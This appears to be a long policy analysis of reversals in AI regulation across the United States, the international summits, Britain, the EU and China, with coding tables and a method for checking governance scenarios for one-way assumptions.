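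The most important preemption proposal of 2026 was a draft bill released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would preempt state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes these as laws on AI development, which is the subject of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal programs into law. Congress had not passed it by the November midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers.

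Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concludes that the result prevents Republicans from passing preemption for at least two years, and that state rules will survive and probably multiply. That is likely right for preemption on Republican terms, but Trahan's part in the June draft shows that some Democrats would accept temporary preemption in exchange for federal rules. Any such deal would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Londono (2026), in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as a reason for Congress to pass light-touch rules. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to assess their exposure now in states with new attorneys general, who can change how a state enforces its law without changing the text.

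### One standard or many?

Supporters of preemption argue that AI developers sell the same model everywhere and should not have to follow "50 discordant" state standards, in the December order's phrase. A single large state can also set policy for the whole country, although its voters elect only part of Congress. California's legislature accepted a version of the argument for uniform rules within the state when it passed SB 53, which bars cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

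For frontier models, though, the patchwork is mild so far. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and a company can easily handle the difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline by meeting the shorter one. The argument is stronger for the wider range of state AI laws, on subjects where states have not copied each other.

Opponents of federal preemption object on legal and practical grounds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the legal argument. EPIC is right about presidents acting alone, but an agency can displace state law if Congress has given it the power. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) made a practical objection, that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

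Preemption also makes regulation depend on federal law alone, so if a later government weakens that law or stops enforcing it, there are no state rules to fall back on. The size of this risk depends on how the federal law is written. A statute with detailed duties would be hard to repeal, but one that leaves the duties to an agency could lose most of its force after a change of administration. The 2025 moratorium would have been a reversal from the start, because it included no federal safety duties to replace the state ones.

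### Representing vetoes and state laws in a scenario

| Date | Instrument | Direction | Cause | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2024 | Veto of SB 1047 | Looser | Economic competition (inferred) | The 10²⁶ threshold and weaker disclosure duties, in SB 53 |
| July 1, 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium | Blocks a loosening | Change within the governing party | State power to regulate; the push for preemption |
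| December 11, 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | Looser | Economic competition | The state statutes |
| March 27, 2026 | Amendments to the RAISE Act | Looser | Economic competition (weakly inferred) | Disclosure duties and the 72-hour deadline |

California enacted frontier AI regulation within a year of the 2024 veto. Preemption has followed a similar course, as a ten-year moratorium failed in 2025 and a three-year version appeared in 2026. After a veto or a lost vote, a scenario should include a branch in which the proposal returns in a milder form. It should also give some probability to the proposal never returning, since these are only two cases and both had persistent sponsors.

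State laws can also reduce the effect of a federal reversal. When Trump revoked the 2023 order, no state law required frontier developers to report on their safety tests. SB 53 now requires large developers whose models exceed the order's computing threshold to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and another federal revocation would not end that requirement.

The number of jurisdictions with a rule affects how likely developers' duties are to all end at once. To use invented numbers, suppose a single national rule has a 20 percent chance of repeal in a given year, which would end every duty. If ten states have the rule instead, each with an independent 20 percent chance of repeal, two repeals are expected that year, but the chance that all ten states repeal is about one in ten million. Repeals are more frequent, but each affects less of the country. If there is also a 5 percent chance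 that Congress preempts all the state rules, the chance that every duty ends rises to about 5 percent, almost all of it from preemption.

Real states are not independent, since New York copied California, so ten of them would provide less protection than the example suggests. A model with many states should therefore give preemption its own probability, and an end date if the law has one. If Congress passed a three-year preemption in 2027, it would expire in 2030, and any state laws that had not been repealed could then apply again.

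## The international summits and Britain: from safety toward growth, and partly back

A promise in a summit declaration can lapse without a repeal if governments stop repeating it, so a coder has to compare the declarations to find reversals. Governments have met four times so far, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.

### What the four texts contain

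The table draws on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), the Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The counts of "risk" include "risks" and compounds such as "risk-based".

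| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Text | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Ministerial Statement | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
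| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| US, UK, China | All three | US and UK | China only | All three |
| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks" from weapons and loss of human oversight | None | None |
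| Uses of "risk" | 18 | 4 (leaders); 22 (ministers) | 1 | 0 |
| Growth and access | Inclusive growth; help for developing countries | Innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety | Access is the first of six priorities | Growth and access are among seven pillars |

The summit texts covered growth from the start. At Bletchley, governments welcomed efforts to promote "inclusive economic growth", favored a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and supported policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. The later summits gave these subjects more space, but the larger change was that catastrophic risk disappeared from the texts.

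The Seoul ministers were more specific about extreme dangers than the Bletchley governments had been. They described models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to work with companies to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no reference to the plan.

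The signatories of the Paris statement commended the first two summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. But the only risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", and most of the statement is about access, market concentration, jobs and energy use.

The New Delhi text goes further in the same direction. At Bletchley, governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of AI's potential risks, whereas in New Delhi they agreed that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. The New Delhi declaration does have a section on secure and trusted AI, so a count of the word "risk" exaggerates the change somewhat. But the section describes no particular harm and recognizes only voluntary measures by companies. Fortune (2026) described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments, although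 none of the earlier declarations was binding either.

### Who declined to sign in Paris

The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement. According to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, Washington gave no reason that day, and a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. Vice President Vance had told the summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and had warned against excessive regulation. The British government later explained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

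The two governments stated nearly opposite objections. Vance feared too much regulation, while Britain complained that the text contained too little on security. The British explanation is hard to reconcile with Britain's endorsement a year later of the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention national security and is no clearer about governance. Britain's wish to stay close to the new American administration may have mattered more, but no official text confirms this.

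China's participation also varied. It signed at Bletchley, appears on neither Seoul list, and returned for Paris and New Delhi. Scenarios that treat international agreement as a single yes-or-no parameter can't show both who signed and what they agreed to. The New Delhi declaration has the broadest membership of the series, including the members CFG requires for its multilateral safety agreement. But it also has the weakest text on safety, and it is non-binding and doesn't restrict any model.

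### What continued

The companies' promises outlasted the summits' focus on them. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) records that ten governments, the EU and a group of leading developers agreed at Bletchley to work together on testing. At Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which promised that before the Paris summit they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Several did. California's SB 53 has since strengthened this commitment by legally requiring large developers to publish such a framework.

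*Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) describes two voluntary commitments that frontier developers made in New Delhi. The first concerns evidence about how people use AI in practice.

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, also continued. The ministers at Seoul had an interim version and asked for the final one before the Paris summit. The final version appeared in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions the report. Governments thus kept receiving regular assessments of extreme risks after they had stopped writing about those risks in their declarations.

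The Paris signatories also reaffirmed a promise to start a global dialogue on AI governance at the United Nations. The dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026. *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026), a report from the UN's news service carried by allAfrica, presented the central question as whether AI can benefit humanity without causing catastrophic harm. The subject of catastrophic harm had returned, in a different forum from the summits.

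### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The second priority brings back the word "safe" but applies it to the use of AI, whereas the Bletchley governments also wanted AI to be developed safely. The Swiss government describes its framework as open to new developments, so the emphasis could still change.

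The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the official in charge. It promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or outcomes, but does not promise a binding agreement. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026), Swiss member of parliament Gerhard Andrey argues that the summit must produce more than a nice group photo. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo (2026).

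### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The institute tests frontier models with the developers' consent, so Britain has been in the voluntary state on the running example's scale ever since.

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative program, repeated the aim but included no AI bill. In January 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer adopted a growth strategy that, in a phrase quoted in Computer Weekly, "mainlines AI into the veins" of the nation. The Guardian reported in February that ministers had delayed a planned AI bill to align with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they wanted a broader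 bill, which would take at least another year.

On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test frontier models and study whether people could keep control of them, although its new name suggested a retreat. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that June.

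That work became politically important under Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026, though his early plans gave little sign that it would. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. An adviser's comments, reported by UnHerd (2026), suggested that his team wanted a less "US-centric" AI strategy, a concern separate from safety. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie expected him to keep speeding up the use of AI in public services and also urged him to introduce a bill, citing polls that showed up to 89 percent support for regulation.

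On November 30 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20 group of major economies to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would rest on four "guardrails":

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
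- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

His main evidence was a letter from the institute. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute, while "highly uncertain", believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited a recent cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry and said there were more AI-assisted attacks in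 November than in the previous six months combined.

The call returns to the concerns of Bletchley, with more emphasis on outside checks, but so far it places no new duty on AI developers. The government has asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. The only bill in the announcement sets cybersecurity rules for essential services, data centers and IT providers, which are mostly potential victims of an attack. No bill regulates the developers, and Labour's 2024 promise remains unfulfilled under its second prime minister.

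### Which explanations fit the dates?

New governments, new hosts, industrial competition and a natural broadening of the agenda could each help explain the move away from safety. Elections alone can't explain it, because it began before either Britain or the United States changed government. *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) made safety one of three goals in May 2024, when Biden was president and Sunak was still prime minister. France also chose its broad themes for the Paris summit during 2024, before Trump returned to office. The change of president does explain why the United States refused to sign in Paris, since the Biden administration had signed at both earlier summits. In Britain, the party that took power in 2024 had promised stricter rules but delayed them once in government.

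The change of host fits the summit titles and agendas better. Each new host chose its own emphasis, and India, which wanted AI's benefits to reach poorer countries, had good reason to put access first. But hosts also need other governments to sign. The New Delhi text had to be acceptable to the United States, China and Russia, and the easiest way to get such a group to agree is to leave out whatever any of them dislikes. The need for agreement may explain the omission of risks just as well as India's own priorities do.

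Adding subjects to the agenda does not explain why severe risks were dropped from it. The Seoul ministers covered innovation, energy use and inclusion, and still wrote more about severe risks than those at any other summit. Competition is a more plausible reason. Britain's growth strategy, the Paris summit and the institute's new name all came within about a month in early 2025, just as the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable model was alarming Western governments. But Starmer had commissioned the strategy the previous summer, so DeepSeek cannot have started Britain's shift toward growth.

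None of these four explanations accounts well for Britain's partial return to safety. Competition had not eased by November 2026, and the same prime minister who had treated AI as a minor issue in the summer made it a priority in the autumn. The timing suggests that he was responding to shocks, namely the institute's warning and the recent cyberattacks. Burnham also needed an agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, which gave him a reason to choose a large international theme.

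The coding scheme needs one more cause for international texts, "change of host". Changes of subject also need a note in the direction field.

| Date | Instrument | Direction | Cause | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 11, 2025 | Paris summit statement | Looser on catastrophic risk; broader in subject | Change of host; economic competition (inferred) | Company frameworks; the AI Safety Report |
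| February 14, 2025 | Renaming of Britain's institute | Narrower in subject | Economic competition (weakly inferred) | Voluntary testing; research on human control |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Looser on catastrophic risk | Change of host | The summit series; the AI Safety Report |
| November 30, 2026 | Burnham's call for a Manchester Compact | Stricter (proposed) | Shock (inferred) | Voluntary testing; the delay to the AI bill |

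No other government has yet signed the proposal in the last entry. Burnham wants agreement by the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, five months after the Geneva meeting. A scenario could therefore plausibly have one of the two meetings endorse strong language on human control and the other leave it out.

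## Reversals without a change of party: the European Union and China

The EU and China have both reversed AI policies without a new party taking power. Since 2019, Ursula von der Leyen has led the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. Xi Jinping has led China's Communist Party since 2012. The 2024 European elections moved the European Parliament to the right, but von der Leyen led the Commission both when it wrote its AI proposals and when it withdrew one and loosened another.

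### The AI Act and the Liability Directive

The AI Act is a single law for all 27 member states. It bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can count as high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, education, credit assessment or policing, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. Developers must manage the risks of these systems, keep technical records, and show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them.

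The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), most of its duties were to begin in stages between February 2025 and August 2027. The bans came first and the high-risk duties last, so lawmakers could still postpone the most burdensome part before any company had to comply with it.

The Commission first retreated on a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in September 2022. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win damages, partly by helping them obtain evidence. On February 11, 2025, the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Some members of Parliament and member states tried to save it (Kroet 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*), but the Commission confirmed the withdrawal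 in July. People harmed by an AI system can still sue under national law and the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software.

The Commission adopted the work program withdrawing the AI Liability Directive on the day Vice President Vance criticized European regulation at the Paris summit. The timing made the withdrawal look like a concession to Washington. His speech can hardly have caused a decision adopted the same day, though earlier American pressure might have contributed. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have had some influence, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. One parliamentary committee had called it premature and unnecessary and wanted it rejected, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*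 also mentions the technology industry's push for simpler rules.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on November 19, 2025, proposed amending the AI Act. Talks between Parliament and the member states failed on April 29, 2026, but negotiators reached a deal on May 7, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The member states gave final approval on June 29, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

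The table gives the main dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus.

| Duty | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, by use (hiring, education, credit, policing) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for generators already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
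| Ban on systems that make "nudified" images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The high-risk duties therefore start 16 or 12 months late, but some effects of the delay will last longer. The duties generally do not apply to a system that was on the market before the start date, unless its design changes significantly. If a company starts selling a hiring system in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the old date, it would have had to comply from the first sale. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

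Lawmakers also weakened some duties permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy; they only have to take measures that support it. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes systems that only assist users or improve performance. Machinery largely moves out of the AI Act, although the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the text, describes this protection as moved rather than dropped.

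The same amendment made other parts of the law stricter. It bans "nudification" apps, which are built to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

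The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, sole supervision of most systems whose developer also makes the underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties. An article in the National Law Review warns companies not to read the amendment as a broad pause. Whether the amendment loosened or tightened the rules depends on the company. A seller of hiring software gained 16 months to comply, while the provider of an image generator with poor safeguards faced a new ban.

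The Omnibus did not delay the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them for serious risks, but they don't have to submit them for government testing before release. The EU therefore still belongs under "none" in the running example, even though its binding duties on these developers are stricter than anything in American federal law.

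### Why the EU changed course

In the recitals, which give the amendment's reasons, lawmakers blame late preparation. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. Without those standards, a company has to guess, for example, how accurate a hiring system must be. Member states had also been slow to set up enforcement authorities. These delays are a good reason to move the dates, but they don't explain why lawmakers narrowed definitions or moved machinery to another law.

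Concern about competitiveness explains those changes better. In a September 2024 report for the Commission, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi argued that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. The Omnibus extends several concessions for small companies to medium-sized ones, and one recital describes its help for manufacturers as a way to "enhance competitiveness and innovation".

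There is also some evidence of lobbying. The Commission's proposal would have amended two laws. The final text also amends a third, the machinery law, so the machinery exemption seems to have been added during the negotiations. AI Law Wiki attributes it to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A wiki is weak evidence about motives, but the claim is plausible because Germany has a large machine-building industry. The evidence for American influence is weaker still, since the recitals don't mention it and domestic causes are enough to explain the delays.

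If standards are late again in the autumn of 2027, companies will have the same argument for another postponement. Lawmakers saw this risk and asked the Commission to have guidance and standards ready in time to avoid further delays. A scenario should still treat December 2, 2027 as a likely date, with some probability that it moves again.

### China's technology crackdown and its easing

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. Until early 2020 the government invested heavily and regulated little. It then turned against the country's largest technology companies. Regulators suspended the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United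 States.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, originally an internet content regulator, became the country's leading AI regulator in this period. It wrote rules for recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and for deepfakes, which took effect in January 2023. The rules created a mandatory register of algorithms and required labels on AI-generated content.

The easing began in late 2022. China's economic growth had fallen from 8.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind. Singer and Sheehan conclude that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and favor growth when they feel vulnerable. By early 2025 DeepSeek's strong performance had restored confidence but the economy remained weak, so they call the period since then a crossroads.

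Their account fits the dates well, but it rests on about one full cycle. The economy and technological confidence fell together in 2022, so the episode can't show which mattered more. Protests against pandemic lockdowns added to the pressure in the same weeks. The theory also gives no clear forecast for the present period, because its two causes now push policy in opposite directions.

The government did not repeal the algorithm and deepfake rules when it eased the crackdown. The deepfake rules took effect after the easing had begun, and regulators reused the algorithm register for generative AI. Anyone coding only the text of Chinese rules would therefore record steady tightening during a period that companies experienced as relief.

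### The 2023 rules on generative AI

Regulators also softened new rules before they took effect. On April 11, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration published draft measures for generative AI services. The draft would have required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data and outputs, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Chinese scholars published proposed changes, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly.

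The final measures appeared in July and took effect on August 15. By then six other regulators had joined in issuing them, including the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that the final text dropped a restriction on profiling users and a duty to verify their real identities. Regulators also relaxed a requirement to retrain a model within three months of learning that it had produced banned content, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. Angela Zhang, a scholar of Chinese law quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2023), said the final version had "significantly watered down" many of the draft's requirements.

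The final measures kept the duty to carry out a security review and register with the government. To code China in the running example, a coder would have to know what officials do with this information. If they test each model and can refuse to register it, China is close to "mandatory", though more because of concerns about political content than about catastrophic risk. If the provider tests its own service and officials only file the result, the entry should be "none".

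### The comprehensive law that has not arrived

China has no single law comparable to the EU's AI Act. In May 2023 the State Council, the country's cabinet, listed drafting an AI law among its legislative priorities, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023). Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reported that the draft would go to the legislature's standing committee in 2024. No draft went to the committee that year, and the government never published one.

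The State Council's 2025 plan replaced the specific AI law with a general promise to advance legislation for AI's "healthy development", according to MLex (2025). A few weeks before the plan, MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) had described lawmakers as cautious, given industry's calls for growth and the rivalry with the United States. But the legislature listed an AI law as a preliminary project in its own 2025 plan, according to BABL AI's *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) likewise treats the law as stalled, so the law is better described as shelved than abandoned.

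Officials have been more encouraging about AI legislation in 2026, but their legislative lists still do not include a comprehensive law. The State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation in the preface to its May plan. The translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* lists 14 bills for submission to the legislature and 28 more in preparation, none of them an AI law. However, the plan allows for unnamed projects that leaders consider urgent.

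The planning agency repeated the promise in July and again on November 3, when an official spoke of "foundational" and comprehensive legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later the legislature's standing committee adopted several laws, including a revised Water Law that had been among the 14 bills on the May list, but none specifically on AI. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the committee also ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. A place on the list is therefore better evidence that a bill is advancing than a promise in a speech or preface.

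China has delayed its comprehensive AI law, but it has not loosened regulation generally and has added binding rules on narrower subjects. Rules on labeling AI-generated content arrived in 2025, around the same time as "AI Plus", a national plan to spread AI through the economy, according to IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law*. An amended Cybersecurity Law with an article on AI took effect on January 1, 2026. According to China Services Info's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law highlighting safe AI development*, the article supports research and computing infrastructure and strengthens monitoring of security risks. The legal directory Chambers describes a move from a standalone law toward building on existing ones, as well as draft rules for AI companions.

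### Campaigns and signals

The crackdown is an example of what scholars of China call campaign-style regulation. Officials enforce broad rules lightly for years, until leaders decide that a problem has become serious. Agencies then act together and make examples of well-known companies, easing off when the leaders' priorities change. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a similar pattern, in which the state often delays sweeping intervention until problems are highly visible and politically important. It says that this tolerance helped China's internet economy grow, but that the sharp swings that can follow may frighten investors and entrepreneurs.

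Vague rules make such campaigns easier. The 2022 algorithm rules required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", a requirement that Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce. A regulator can ignore a clause like that for years and then, without any change to the law, invoke it against almost any platform.

China's leaders signal their priorities through speeches and planning documents, and ministries, local governments and companies look for changes in the wording. The premier's 2026 work report called for "improving AI governance", the first such language in one of these reports, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The same report urged faster adoption of AI agents. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) found a similar mix in the new five-year plan. This wording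 suggests that leaders care more about control than they did in 2023, but it doesn't show that any company has to do anything differently.

### Are governments without party alternation steadier?

An EU reversal usually appears in legal texts, as a new date, a narrower definition or a withdrawn proposal. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, and companies could follow its progress. In China, a reversal appears in enforcement, in changes between draft and final rules, and in items dropped from legislative plans. It can be much faster. In November 2020, regulators halted Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin.

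The coding scheme needs another cause, "unready implementation", for rules that governments delay because the standards or institutions behind them are not ready.

| Date | Instrument | Direction | Cause | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | China: enforcement against large technology companies | Stricter | Change within the governing party (inferred) | The 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 |
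| Late 2022 | China: easing of enforcement | Looser | Economic competition; shock | The algorithm and deepfake rules |
| July 2023 | China: final rules on generative AI | Looser than the draft | Economic competition | Security reviews and registration |
| February 11, 2025 | EU: planned withdrawal of the Liability Directive | Looser | Economic competition (inferred) | National and product liability law |
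| May 2025 | China: AI law left off the State Council's plan | Delay | Economic competition (inferred) | Narrower binding rules; work on a law |
| July 27, 2026 | EU: amendment of the AI Act | Mixed | Unready implementation; economic competition | Most high-risk duties, with later dates |

Some evidence supports the claim that countries without party alternation have steadier policy. American federal policy changed direction four times between January 2025 and June 2026. EU policy changed direction once, in February 2025, if the mixed Omnibus counts as part of the same loosening. China's changes, in late 2022 and perhaps again in 2025, were spread over a longer period. China's aims have also been steadier than its methods, since its leaders have kept their 2030 goal and their insistence on controlling political content throughout.

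But party alternation explains little of the difference. Three of the four American turns happened under one president. Britain changed its governing party in 2024, but its policy stayed in the voluntary state. The counts also depend on how finely a coder divides each record.

The size of the swings also weighs against the claim. The 2025 American revocation ended a reporting requirement for a handful of developers. China's crackdown extended well beyond AI. Singer and Sheehan write that the government decimated industries worth tens of billions of dollars, including private tutoring. A company could reasonably prefer several small American reversals to one campaign like China's.

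The number of people who must agree to a change seems to affect policy reversals more than whether parties take turns in office. Amending the AI Act took the Commission, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of the member states, and the amendments left most of the Act in place. A US president can revoke an executive order alone, and China's leaders can redirect enforcement without passing a law. This explanation fits these cases better than party alternation does, but three or four governments are too few to establish it as a rule.

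### Gaps in the evidence on enforcement

Outsiders know about China's crackdown mainly through a few famous companies. They know much less about the easing, because regulators rarely announce that they have stopped enforcing a rule. A fall in published fines could mean that officials have become lenient, that companies now comply, or that officials give warnings in private. Much of the evidence on the shelved law is also indirect, consisting of official lists and outsiders' interpretations of them.

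The EU publishes its laws and negotiating positions, but there is almost no evidence yet on how it will enforce the parts that the Omnibus changed. The high-risk duties have not begun, and the nudification ban has applied only since December 2. The AI Office's wider powers are also new, and lawmakers reminded the Commission to give it enough money and permanent staff. If the office is short of both, the EU could end up applying its rules more loosely without amending them again.

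A coder should therefore mark the practice entry "unknown" when there is no direct evidence. For China between 2023 and 2026, "probably looser than in 2021" is about as precise as the public record allows.

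## Checking a scenario set for one-way assumptions

By the end of 2026 the United States, California, Britain, the EU and China had all changed direction on AI at least once. A scenario set in which no government changes direction may rest on a one-way assumption that governance only strengthens or only weakens over the period. Authors rarely state this assumption, and some may not know they are making it, so readers have to infer it from the definitions of the variables and the endings of the scenarios.

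### The procedure

The check needs only the document and a blank table, with a row for each governance variable and a column for each date. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025, needs many columns, while a two-by-two grid may need only one. It also helps to find out when the set was written, because official scenarios can come out more than a year after they are written, and it would be unfair to blame their authors for missing events that happened after they finished writing.

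1. List the governance variables. Include the axes, but also any rule, regulator or agreement that comes up only in a story. Schiff, a political scientist, offers a useful checklist that includes centralization, the strength of monitoring and enforcement, and private or shared control.
2. Enter each variable's value at every date the text gives, and leave the other cells blank. It is tempting to draw a straight line from the present to the end state, but that line would be the reader's assumption and not the authors'.
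3. Look for a reversal, such as a rule that someone withdraws or an agreement that breaks down. A value that stays low throughout is not a reversal.
4. Ask what could cause one. Look for elections, changes of leader, shocks and economic slumps within the period, and check whether the authors connect any of them to policy.
5. Check whether the authors expect the final state to last or simply stop at the end date.

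Suppose a scenario has the United States in the voluntary state in 2026 and the mandatory state in 2030. If it also has Congress tightening the rules a little every year in between, it assumes a trend. Leaving those years out is a much smaller fault, because a reader can still fill them in with reversals without contradicting the text.

### Britain's 2023 scenarios

The most detailed of the early sets is *AI 2030 Scenarios*, which the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote quickly in 2023 to inform the Bletchley summit but did not publish until April 2025. The set has five axes: AI capability, access to models, safety, use and global cooperation. Two extreme values for each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. GO-Science eliminated the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts' votes helped choose the final five.

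Government regulation appears on only one of these axes, global cooperation, and domestic regulation has no axis. At the high end of global cooperation, countries "align regulations", and at the low end they "take regulations in different directions". This covers differences between countries but not changes over time. When GO-Science tested the scenarios with members of the public, it had to widen one of the factors so that participants could discuss laws when they ranked priorities.

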